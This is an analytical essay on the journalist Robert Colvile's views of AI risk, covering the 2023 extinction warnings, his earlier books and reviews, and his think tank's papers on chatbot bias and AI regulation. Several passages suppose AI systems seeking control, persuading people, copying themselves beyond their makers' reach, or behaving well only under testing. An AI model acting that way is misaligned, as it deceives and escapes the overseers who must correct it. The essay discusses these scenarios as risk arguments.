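# Robert Colvile on the risks and benefits of advanced AI

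## Who Colvile is and what the AI warnings say

Robert Colvile is a British journalist and policy writer. He ran the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a centre-right think tank in London, from 2017 until September 2026, and became a political columnist for The Sunday Times in June 2020. During those years a growing number of AI researchers, and the heads of several AI companies, warned that AI could cause a disaster comparable to a nuclear war, or even human extinction. Colvile came to the subject as a reporter with a long interest in technology and as an advocate of economic growth. He has written little about extinction directly.

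### Colvile's career

According to his website, Colvile spent the first decade of his career at The Daily Telegraph, where his jobs included news reporter, technology writer, science page editor and leader writer. He finished there as Associate Editor (Comment), in charge of the paper's opinion pages in print and online. He then became the first news director of BuzzFeed UK and oversaw its coverage of the 2015 general election. After that he went freelance, writing on politics and technology, and published *The Great Acceleration* (2016), a book on how technology speeds up life, business and politics.

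Colvile moved into policy by running CapX, a comment website that the CPS owns, and took over the think tank itself after the 2017 election. Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph founded the CPS in 1974. Under Colvile it worked mainly on domestic policy, with prosperity as its main theme. In 2019 he took leave to write the Conservative Party's election manifesto with Munira Mirza and Rachel Wolf. He says the manifesto included dozens of CPS policies.

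He no longer directs the CPS, although older biographies still give him the title. Steerpike (2026), in *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher’s think tank*, reported in July that Colvile was stepping down but would stay involved. The economist and broadcaster Liam Halligan succeeded him in September. Colvile still works at the CPS part-time, on small businesses and entrepreneurship, according to Halligan (2026), in *We have to get out of this high-debt, high-tax, low-growth doom loop*. It is less clear whether he still holds his other two posts. *Robert Colvile*, a profile from the Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, describes him as editor-in-chief of CapX and a Sunday Times columnist. The profile lists an essay of his from March 2026. Halligan did not mention either job when he wrote about the handover.

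None of this work was AI research. Colvile's authority on AI comes from following technology for years as a journalist and knowing how a government turns an idea into a policy. The CPS also has strong views on what Britain needs. In the article that announced his arrival, Halligan put Britain's economic growth at no more than 1.1 per cent in any year from 2023 to 2025, and called for less regulation and cheaper energy. People who see slow growth as the country's main problem will welcome a technology that could raise output, and will want a strong justification for any rule that slows it down. Colvile probably shares some of that outlook, having led the organisation for nine years, but this is weak evidence of what he thinks about extinction. So are the papers on AI that the CPS published under other people's names.

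### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm from which humanity could still recover.

If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a virus that killed a hundred million people, roughly one person in eighty, it would be among the worst events in history. The survivors could still rebuild and pass stricter laws on laboratories. But if AI systems gained control of the world's power stations, factories and weapons, kept people alive for as long as they were useful, and then let everyone die, nobody would be left to learn from it.

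This matters for policy because governments usually regulate by trial and error. Much of aviation safety, for instance, comes from studying crashes. Governments can still learn this way after a catastrophe, though with terrible losses, but extinction would leave no second attempt. Anyone who takes the existential risk seriously therefore has a reason to want safeguards in place before the dangerous system exists. How much they can justify giving up for those safeguards depends on how likely they think the disaster is.

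### The warnings of 2023

Three warnings made the subject front-page news in the spring of 2023. The first, in March, was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It came shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable large language model (an AI system that learns from text in order to produce text). The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to the pause.

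The signatories argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, not even their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether companies should automate all jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Propaganda and unemployment are serious problems, but people can recover from them, whereas a permanent loss of control is an existential risk. A reader could easily accept some of these concerns and reject others.

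The letter's signatories also wanted to shift the burden of proof to AI developers. In most industries, a company may sell a new product unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Medicines are the best-known exception, and the signatories wanted a rule at least as strict for powerful AI. They said developers should go ahead only once there was well-founded confidence that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, and that more powerful systems should require more confidence. This is probably the hardest part of the letter to accept for someone who thinks Britain already regulates too much.

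In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. They wanted laboratories to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They looked forward to a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapted. To show that restraint was possible, they cited human cloning and a few other technologies that society had already held back.

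The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no joint pause followed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed. Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75, giving his age as one reason. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reports that he also wanted to speak freely about the danger of AI. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but had changed his mind. In an interview for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, but "I think they soon may be."

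Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* sets out the argument Hinton made at a conference that week. A physicist who wants to teach a friend quantum mechanics faces a long and painful job, but when one copy of an AI model learns something, every other copy can have it at once. Hinton therefore expected digital systems to overtake people. He thought someone would eventually let such a system set its own subgoals, which are intermediate aims that help it complete a task. More control helps with almost any task, so the system would probably seek control. It would not need robots for this, because a machine much cleverer than people could persuade them to act on its behalf. Hinton saw this as leading to an existential risk, with humanity as "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

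A critic can challenge each step. One can doubt that sharing knowledge quickly amounts to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, or that developers would fail to notice a system pursuing control. Hinton offered an argument about what such machines would tend to do, but he gave no experimental evidence or probability, and he admitted that he had no solution.

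He also thought that stopping AI development might be the rational choice but that it was naive to expect it, because Google is competing with Microsoft and the United States with China. He added that the benefits in fields such as medicine make the work harder to give up.

The shortest of the three warnings came at the end of the month. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers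 kept the text brief to show how many experts shared that concern.

The sentence is so short that it leaves out any probability, date or policy. Its signatories could all agree that extinction deserved attention and still disagree about what to do next. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, and their companies went on building more powerful systems. Critics could read those three signatures as a sign of bad faith or as advertising for a very powerful product, but the signatures are equally consistent with the three men thinking the danger real and believing they would handle it better than their rivals.

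### From a pause to a prohibition

The demands have since grown. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter.

The pause had a short minimum length but would have stopped the next model that each laboratory wanted to train. The prohibition has no end date, but it covers only a kind of system that did not exist in 2025, so developers could keep improving AI for medicine or office work. Someone who cares mostly about economic gains might therefore mind the prohibition less than the pause. It is hard to decide which systems the prohibition should cover, however, because a laboratory training a more capable general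 model may not know in advance what the model will be able to do.

A British prohibition could stop work at Google DeepMind's offices in London, but not at OpenAI in California or a laboratory in China. An opponent can argue that if Britain acted alone, it would lose an industry and remain exposed to the same danger from abroad. A British supporter of prohibition therefore has to argue for an international agreement and explain why other governments would keep to it. Hinton suggested in 2023 that a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good start for military AI. Hamilton objected that the convention had not prevented likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. Hinton was hopeful because an AI takeover would be bad for every country, which gives rivals a common interest that they lack in most arms talks.

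### Three separate questions

People who talk about "taking AI risk seriously" often combine three questions: whether AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction at all, how likely that is and how soon it might happen, and what governments should do about it. An answer to one leaves the others largely open. In 2023, Hinton thought extinction was possible and the danger fairly near, but he did not expect anyone to stop. Someone could just as consistently think extinction far-fetched and still want strict regulation because of fraud, unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism.

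Someone can accept that AI could end humanity and still reject a pause for several respectable reasons. The pause might not hold, because careless laboratories could carry on and catch up with the careful ones that stopped. Six months may also be too short to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve. One might prefer other tools, such as audits, liability and the tracking of computing power, which the pause letter called for alongside the pause. Delay also does harm if the technology would otherwise cure diseases or make a stagnant economy grow.

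Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so a six-month pause would lose 500,000 lives. Suppose the pause would also lower the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, sixteen times the number lost, even before counting future generations. The pause would then be an easy choice. But if it lets a reckless developer take the lead, the chance of extinction may go up, and the pause would lose lives through both delayed medicine and greater risk. Nobody knows the true figures. A supporter and an opponent of the pause may agree about how terrible extinction would be and differ only on whether stopping for six months makes it less likely.

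Newspaper columnists write mostly about what governments should do. A columnist may oppose new AI rules because they think the danger is imaginary, or because they think it is real but the rules are useless. Telling which requires a passage about the danger itself. Colvile's enthusiasm for growth and his columns on other subjects do not show which view he holds.

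## What he wrote before 2023 about progress and AI takeover

Colvile set out his view of technology in his book *The Great Acceleration* in spring 2016 and defended it in a book review in 2020. He wrote directly about forecasts of an AI takeover in a September 2016 review of three books about intelligent machines.

### The Great Acceleration

In *Have we reached the end of 'The Great Acceleration'?* (2020), Colvile summed up his book *The Great Acceleration* as an argument that the world is speeding up and that this is "on balance a good thing". In the book's summary on his website, he calls this acceleration the most exciting process in the world and expects it to improve everyone's life, but he also warns of "extraordinary turbulence".

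The words "on balance" allow for a lot of harm. In his popsciencebooks review, *The Great Acceleration* (2016), the science writer Brian Clegg found the same pattern in chapter after chapter. Colvile takes an area of life such as friendship, news or finance, describes the frightening effects of speed, and then argues that the benefits outweigh them. Clegg found some of this convincing, for example on young people and social media, but he thought the reassurance was much weaker than the alarm in the chapters on finance and politics.

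One danger Colvile admits is to jobs. He expected technology to squeeze the middle of many industries, as it had in publishing, where a few authors sell enormously and most earn very little. In a passage from *The Great Acceleration* that a reader quotes on Goodreads, he predicted a growing divide between educated city-dwellers who profit from speed and people stuck in low-wage jobs and "threatened by automation". According to Kirkus Reviews, he closed the book by calling for imaginative leaders who could stop a "techno-Utopia for the few" from becoming a dystopia for everyone else. These dangers all concern who gains and who loses, and a government that handles them badly can change its taxes, schools and benefits later.

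High-frequency trading comes closer to a loss of control. Computer programs buy and sell shares faster than any person can follow, profiting from tiny differences in price. The programs react to one another, so if enough of them sell because prices are falling, they push prices down further and trigger more selling before anyone has worked out what is going on. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes and then regained much of it. According to SoBrief's automated summary of *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile used the crash to warn that tightly connected systems can spread instability faster than people can understand it.

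Readers disagree about how worried he was. One Goodreads reviewer complained that he saw no downside to high-frequency trading, and another praised his balance. Clegg finished the book thinking the financial system was "pretty much out of human control". Colvile probably described the danger and then judged it manageable, as he did elsewhere. In *Fast and furious* (The Spectator, 2016), the critic Steven Poole reports that Colvile preferred regulation to an abrupt slowdown in both finance and politics, and that his general advice was to "develop the right strategies to cope".

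Coping worked fairly well for the Flash Crash. Prices recovered, and investigators could study the crash afterwards, though they kept arguing about the cause. A trading program also can't act outside the market, so an exchange can stop the damage by halting trading.

There is less evidence of what Colvile wrote about AI itself. SoBrief lists AI with genetic engineering as a field in which he thought progress might move faster than public institutions, and includes a well-known thought experiment about paperclips. Suppose somebody tells an extremely capable AI system to make as many paperclips as it can. More metal and energy mean more paperclips, so the system takes resources that people need to live. It doesn't hate anyone, and it need not be conscious. Its makers gave it a goal that left out everything else they cared about. In SoBrief's account, Colvile didn't treat this outcome as likely,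 but he wanted developers to deal with safety and accountability before they released such systems.

An automated summary can misreport a book, so this is weak evidence by itself, but a Goodreads reader's account gives it some support. The reader called AI Colvile's "one bugaboo", the exception to his optimism, and said that he worried about "the replacement of humans entirely". That might mean replacement at work or replacement as a species. Still, the two accounts suggest that Colvile knew the argument for existential risk by 2016 and took it somewhat seriously. If SoBrief is right about safety before release, he also made an exception to his usual advice. People can find ways to cope with social media while they are using it, but the paperclip system may leave no time for that.

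### Growth and the case against slowing down

Four years later The Spectator asked Colvile to review *Slowdown*, in which the Oxford geographer Danny Dorling argues that the acceleration is already ending and that people should be glad. Dorling expects China's population to peak at 1.5 billion and fall to one billion by the end of the century, and he finds a similar slowing in technological progress, the number of books published and economic growth. He looks forward to an older, wiser and much more socialist society.

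Colvile found the population forecasts persuasive and most of the rest absurd. He answered Dorling's hope that people would use extra leisure sustainably with "Has the man not heard of Netflix?" His main complaint was that Dorling treats capitalism as something a greedy few do to everybody else, whereas Colvile thinks people choose it because they want what it produces.

The serious part of his case comes from the economist Dambisa Moyo, whom Colvile had once asked about "degrowth", the idea that rich societies should deliberately stop expanding their economies. She told him to visit her parents in Zambia, where even middle-class professionals put up with regular power cuts, and then to go into the countryside and "see what lack of growth can do". Without reliable electricity, a family can't keep food or medicine cold, and children can't read after dark.

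It is a good answer to anyone who thinks growth is only about buying more things. It is weaker support for developing the most advanced technology as fast as possible. Engineers have known how to build a reliable electricity supply for more than a century, and Zambia's power cuts come from a lack of money, investment and maintenance. The world could slow down work on the most powerful AI systems and still build power stations in Zambia. A defender of Colvile could reply that new technology often becomes cheap enough for poor countries fairly quickly, as mobile phones did, and that AI might do the same for medical advice or teaching, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

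According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), Dorling's *Slowdown* expresses doubt that humanity is on the verge of human-level AI. Colvile didn't discuss AI in his review of the book.

### "Dancing with robots"

Colvile's clearest early piece on AI takeover is *Dancing with robots*, in The Spectator (2016). It opens with a 2012 Google experiment in which a team fed ten million random YouTube images into an AI network, which learned to pick out cats without being told what a cat was. Colvile then writes that the new methods promise better medical diagnoses, devices, recipes and lives, and perhaps, before long, new Beatles songs.

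He then discusses the fears, mostly by reporting other people's. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), warned that the future would be a hard struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not a "comfortable hammock". The philosopher Bertrand Russell, reviewing one of Wiener's books in 1951, asked whether human beings were necessary. Colvile connects Russell's question to the worry that machines will take people's jobs. He writes that "we are growing increasingly alarmed", meaning society at large, but doesn't say whether he shares the alarm.

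The first of the three books is *Rise of the Machines* by Thomas Rid, a professor of war studies. Rid traces people's dependence on machines to the Second World War, when aircraft became too fast for gunners to aim at by eye. The gunners needed radar to find the target, guns that pointed themselves at its predicted position, and shells that exploded when they detected metal nearby. In Rid's account, people handed over control one task at a time because they would otherwise have missed. Colvile liked the military chapters but thought the book was unfocused.

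Colvile raises extinction when he discusses Margaret Boden, an AI academic. He says her short introduction gives a clear understanding of the "enduring limitations" of AI, in particular on whether a self-aware machine could arise and "scour us puny humans from the planet". His examples of such a machine are Skynet, the military network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His tone is comic, but he treats the limits as real, and he defers to Boden as someone who "really knows her stuff" without explaining her reasons.

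Even if Boden was right, her point covers only part of the danger. A machine could pursue a goal in ways that kill people without ever becoming self-aware, as in the paperclip story. Hinton's 2023 argument that a system free to set its own subgoals would probably seek more control doesn't require self-awareness either. Colvile had good reason to doubt that Skynet was coming, but he would have needed a different argument to dismiss the danger of a competent machine with a badly chosen goal.

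He recommends the third book, Luke Dormehl's *Thinking Machines*, to readers who want to know about what he jokingly calls "our robotic soon-to-be overlords". He also says that all three writers show how people build their own biases into machines.

The ending is harder to interpret. Colvile notes that people have forecast an AI takeover since computing began. In 1960 the computing pioneer Herbert Simon said that within ten years machines would probably match the brain at solving problems and handling information. When a junior colleague scolded another researcher in the 1970s for promising that robots would soon pick up people's socks, the researcher pointed out that all his dates fell after his retirement. Colvile writes that today's forecasts may be just as premature, "but perhaps not". He says humans and robots have grown closer during their long dance, and "surprisingly soon, we may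 find them starting to take the lead."

Colvile commits himself to very little here. He uses "may" and "perhaps" to leave both possibilities open, and his image of a dancing partner who leads implies control, not killing. But he had just told two funny stories about failed forecasts, and he chose not to laugh at the new ones as well. In 2016 he evidently thought that AI might soon gain a great deal of control over people's lives, but he gave no opinion on whether it might kill them.

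### The argument from failed forecasts

Other people draw a firmer conclusion from the history Colvile told. They argue that because experts have wrongly forecast human-level AI since 1960, sensible people should ignore today's forecasts as more of the same.

The premise about the past is sound. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls checking the record of well-known futurists in 2022 and finding both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong. More recent forecasters have also done badly. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That didn't happen, and Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, notes that Musk now says AI will be superhuman at every digital task by the end of 2027. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four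 misses among the five prominent forecasts it has settled. One of the misses is Hinton's prediction about AI replacing radiologists, which weakens the case for relying on his judgement of dates. But five forecasts is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than most.

The weak premise is that today's forecasts resemble the old ones. Simon was too optimistic about the speed of progress, and the argument works now only if forecasters still are. Lately most of them have been too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.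 Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems that its AI had found.

Todd was more optimistic than most about AI progress but still underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that figure by July. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised within six months would have done well. By that standard, some of the famous missed predictions were off by a year or so, whereas Simon was wrong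 by decades.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, several of them his own, and 18 months is a short time. He also found that most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on employment or the size of the economy. His results show that nobody can now assume forecasts about AI are exaggerated, though they don't prove that the next one will be too cautious. Sceptics also get things wrong. Luu records that Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and that Meta's revenue then rose 22 per cent in 2025.

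A run of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone could announce every decade from the 1960s on that human-level AI will arrive within ten years. If it arrived in the 2030s, that person would finally be right, but anyone checking the record in 2029 would have seen only failures. Those failures justify distrust of the forecaster's method, but judging whether human-level AI is close requires looking at the machines themselves.

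None of this makes extinction likely. Colvile introduces Simon as an example of "forecasts of an AI takeover", but Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, and Todd scores the same kind of forecast. Whether very capable machines would turn on people or slip out of their control is a separate question, and a mathematics score provides little evidence about it. Past forecasts can't settle it either, because anyone alive to check predictions of human extinction will find that they have failed.

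In another Spectator review, Poole compared the danger from AI to the danger from a large asteroid, which is unlikely to hit the Earth but would be bad enough to deserve attention anyway. The comparison is a fair reason to look into the danger, but it can't help anyone decide how much to spend on it, because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike and nobody has a similar record for AI.

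### The argument from net benefit

The argument that best fits Colvile's book is that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm, so people should accept AI, as another new technology, and deal with the problems as they come up.

Few people would give up antibiotics, electric light or cheap food to be rid of the harms of modern industry, so the claim about the past is strong. But it is a claim about the overall effect, and some people can lose badly even when that effect is good. Colvile's passage on automation matters because a worker whose trade disappears at 55 may never share in the gains. His optimism also depends on politicians doing their part, as he admits at the end of the book.

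The larger difficulty is in generalizing from past technologies to AI. Humanity survived every harm in the historical record and could learn from it, which is partly why progress looks so good in hindsight. If AI carries even a small risk of extinction, the average result of earlier inventions is little evidence that the risk is worth taking.

Colvile could reply, as Moyo's remark suggests, that refusing a technology isn't safe either. People die of diseases that faster science would have cured, and poor countries stay poor for longer. Slower progress might also leave humanity more exposed to other disasters, such as a pandemic. So the possibility of extinction can't settle the question alone, and one has to ask how much risk a delay would remove and what harm it would do.

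The following calculation is an illustration and not Colvile's. Suppose that a future in which AI goes well has a value of 100, that extinction has a value of zero, and that a delay reduces the value by one unit, or 1 per cent of what is at stake. If the chance of extinction is *p* without the delay and *q* with it, going ahead is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, and delaying is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 1. Delaying is better only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point (*p* − *q* > 0.01).

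If the risk is 5 per cent and delay cuts it to 3 per cent, going ahead is worth 95 and delaying is worth 96, so delaying is better. If delay cuts the risk only to 4.5 per cent, delaying is worth 94.5, so going ahead is better. A person could be very frightened by a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still rationally oppose the second delay.

The answer depends heavily on what one counts. Six months is 1 per cent of fifty years, so the one-point threshold roughly suits a six-month pause for someone who cares about the next fifty years and expects the benefits to arrive evenly. Someone who looks 500 years ahead would need the pause to cut the risk by only a tenth of a point. Longer delays need much larger cuts. On the fifty-year view, a ten-year ban would give up 20 per cent of the value at stake and would have to cut the risk by 20 points, which is impossible if the risk was only 5 per cent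 to begin with. If careful developers stop while reckless ones carry on, *q* could be higher than *p*, and delay would then be a mistake even if it sacrificed none of the benefits.

Colvile's early writing is mainly relevant to the harms of delay, which he clearly thought were large. He gives no figure in either of his Spectator reviews for the chance of extinction or for how much a delay might reduce it.

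## What he and his think tank have said since 2023

Colvile has no known response to the 2023 warnings, including the pause letter and Hinton's argument, though he may well have discussed them in his Sunday Times column, which is behind a paywall. The Spectator has published at least two of his articles since then, one in June 2024 about taming the Treasury and one in October 2025 about Thatcherism, but neither headline mentions AI.

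Colvile has commented on one danger from AI, political bias. In October 2024 the CPS published a study of the politics of chatbots, which he called a "hugely important paper". He was running the CPS at the time, and directors tend to praise what their organisations publish, so his praise is slightly weaker evidence of his views. It still suggests that he thought biased chatbots were a serious problem.

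### Rozado's test of 24 language models

For *The Politics of AI* (2024), David Rozado, an academic based in New Zealand, put political questions to 24 large language models, with a focus on Britain and the EU. He found that 23 of them gave left-leaning answers in almost every category of question. The exception was a model designed to be right of centre.

That exception suggests that developers can change a model's politics deliberately, so a left-wing slant isn't inevitable. The developers of the other 23 may not have intended one, since models learn from text and then, usually, from people who rate their answers, and either source could introduce a slant.

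The CPS said in a press release, *Left-leaning bias ‘commonplace’ in AI powered chatbots, shows new report* (2024), that this matters because search engines give people a range of results, whereas a chatbot gives them "what may appear to be a definitive summation". Someone who asks a search engine how Britain could make housing cheaper might get links to a tenants' group, a builders' lobby and a few newspapers, and can see that they disagree. A chatbot might give them a single paragraph in favour of rent controls. If it leaves out planning reform, the reader may never learn about that option.

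Rozado's result has limits. Somebody has to decide which answers count as left-leaning, and the centre of a left-right scale may not match public opinion. A model that recommends public ownership of the railways gives a left-wing answer, but polls regularly find that most British voters agree with it. The 23 results also aren't independent, because developers train their models on much of the same internet text. And a slanted answer doesn't necessarily change anyone's vote. Measuring that effect would require following chatbot users and comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

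The models Rozado tested are now old, but researchers keep finding bias in newer ones. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes how researchers asked chatbots to take positions on statements from the 2022 and 2026 Danish candidate tests, which are questionnaires that voters use to find politicians who agree with them. The researchers mapped the answers on two scales, one for economic policy and one for freedom and authority, and found that popular chatbots still favoured certain parties.

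Business Today (2026) reports a Washington Post test from June 2026 with a stronger result. About 80 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's model contained only left-leaning arguments, 17 per cent contained arguments from both sides, and 3 per cent contained only right-leaning ones. Colvile's concern has held up fairly well. A one-sided answer is sometimes right, when the evidence points one way, but these questions were about contentious policies, and it is hard to believe that the left has the only good arguments on four-fifths of them.

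### Why bias is a different risk from loss of control

A biased chatbot does harm through what it tells people. Loss of control means that an AI system acts on a goal its makers didn't intend and they can't stop it. Either problem can occur without the other. A chatbot that can only write text could recommend socialism in every answer, and a system that gives balanced accounts of tax policy could copy itself onto computers its makers can't reach.

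Researchers also need different tests for them. Rozado could detect bias by asking questions and reading the answers, because a slanted model usually gives slanted answers whether or not anyone is checking. A system with a goal of its own might behave well in a test because good behaviour keeps it running, so a researcher who reads only its answers might learn very little about what it would do later.

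The remedies differ even more. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can use another one, and a company can make money by offering a more conservative model. Competition gives people some protection from bias, which should appeal to a think tank that believes in markets. But it doesn't protect them from a system that escapes control, because a careless company's system can harm even people who chose a careful company's product. Competition may even increase that danger if it pushes developers to release systems before testing them properly.

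AI companies have said publicly that they want their chatbots to be neutral, and the Washington Post's results suggest that they haven't managed it. The one real connection to fears about losing control of AI is that developers have trained systems with tendencies they say they don't want, which is a small, harmless version of what people fear. This is only modest evidence for those fears, because a political slant is a flaw in what a model writes. Several more steps separate that from a machine that seeks power, and each needs its own argument.

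Colvile may have noticed this connection, or he may regard chatbot bias as an ordinary media problem, like a newspaper that hides its politics. His praise for Rozado is consistent with either view. His concern about bias doesn't indicate what he thinks about the risk of extinction, because many people worry about one and dismiss the other as a fantasy or a distraction.

### What the CPS published about extinction

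The CPS took up the extinction question in 2023 through Matthew Feeney, then its head of technology. Soon after the pause letter, he was the guest on *AI-pocalypse now?*, an episode of CapX's podcast. CapX introduced the episode by referring to "breathless predictions of AI-induced doom" and named Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Andrew Yang as signatories of the letter. It then asked how well-founded the fear was that a superintelligent AI might make humanity obsolete, and called unemployment and disinformation the "more prosaic and immediate concern".

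A second episode, CapX's *The big AI debate*, was more even in tone. Feeney appeared with Connor Axiotes, who led work on risk policy at the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank. CapX called the choice between "doomers" and utopians a false dichotomy and described the prospect of human-level AI as unnerving. One guest thought talking about "AI policy" was about as useful as talking about "electricity policy".

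The comparison with electricity is good up to a point. Nobody writes a single law for electricity, because faulty wiring, power-station emissions and household bills are separate problems. Discriminatory algorithms and fake videos of politicians are separate problems too. But engineers never had to worry that electricity would design its own power stations or that a better generator would escape human control. Splitting AI into separate topics is sensible as long as loss of control remains one of them.

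The CPS set out its position at greater length in October 2023, three weeks before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Feeney (2023), in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, challenged widely cited concerns about AI at a time of constant warnings that the technology could upend economies, disrupt democratic institutions and "even destroy civilisations". Coupland (2023), announcing the paper for the CPS in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, wrote more bluntly that "sci-fi narratives about the destructive potential of AI are popular" but "overblown".

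Feeney is the paper's only named author, and Colvile isn't known to have endorsed its argument. He ran the think tank that published it, so he presumably thought it worth publishing, but think-tank directors often publish work they only partly agree with. Colvile didn't write the word "overblown", though he had made his own jokes about Skynet and HAL in 2016.

### Is the danger overblown?

The CPS has a fair point about films. People find it easier to imagine a disaster they have watched on screen, and they probably think it more likely as a result. Hollywood's machines also tend to resent their makers, and resentment plays little part in the case researchers make. But whether something has appeared in fiction is a poor guide to whether it will happen. Novelists wrote about Moon landings long before anyone managed one, and they also wrote about time machines, which nobody has built.

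A danger can be "overblown" and still be enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 20 per cent and the true figure is 1 per cent. The public would be overestimating the chance by a factor of twenty, but a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is still 80 million deaths on average, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. The danger would be small enough to ignore only if the chance were far below 1 per cent, and showing that the popular stories are silly is not enough to establish that.

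Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who called the summit, made a version of this argument two weeks after Feeney's paper came out. Computer Weekly reports that he told people not to lose sleep over superintelligence and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He added that, however unlikely these risks were, "if they did manifest themselves, the consequences would be incredibly serious". So a Conservative who wanted Britain to do well out of AI could share most of the CPS's scepticism and still think the danger was a matter for government.

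A government that applied Sunak's argument every time would soon be bankrupt, because anyone can invent a terrible disaster, attach a tiny probability to it and demand money to prevent it. Some threshold is necessary, and a sceptic can say that extinction caused by AI falls below it. But AI differs from an invented disaster because Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories have said the danger deserves priority. Expert opinion can be wrong, as the history of AI forecasts shows, but it is enough to justify examining the risk carefully.

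The best reply to the CPS is Nielsen's (2025) argument, in *ASI existential risk*, that the basic danger is the "raw power" superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue machine implausible and so wrongly dismiss existential risk as a whole. In his view, an AI system could cause a disaster by doing exactly what its user asks.

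Aum Shinrikyo illustrates the barrier he has in mind, which is a lack of skill. The Japanese cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its lack of skill probably saved a great many lives. An obedient AI system that was better at biology than any human expert could have made up for it.

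A defender of Feeney could reply that knowing how to make a pathogen isn't the same as making one, which takes equipment, materials and practice. Governments could therefore require companies that sell custom DNA to check their customers, rather than regulate AI developers. The defender could add that the same AI systems would help honest scientists design vaccines, and that even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors on remote islands, making catastrophe more likely than extinction.

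These answers reduce the danger but don't remove it. Checks on DNA orders work only if nearly every supplier in the world runs them. Vaccines take time to make and distribute, while an attacker can choose the moment and has to succeed only once. Several engineered diseases released together might also kill people who would have survived just one. How much weight to give all this depends mostly on how capable AI systems become, which people disagreed about in 2023.

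Nielsen's argument also implies that the benefits of AI are hard to separate from the danger, because the knowledge needed to design a new medicine includes a good deal about how to harm a human body. He adds that much of the work on making AI systems do what people want is well-intentioned but speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, an obedient superintelligence would be both the source of the growth the CPS hopes for and a serious danger in itself.

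### Rules for AI

The CPS wasn't against regulation. Feeney wanted rules that would support safe use, calm public concern and avoid stifling innovation. Coupland presented the Bletchley summit as a chance for Britain to lead on regulation while showing it was open to the industry. Those aims fit together well for everyday products. A hospital is more likely to buy an AI tool for reading scans if a regulator has checked it, so a good rule can help the industry grow.

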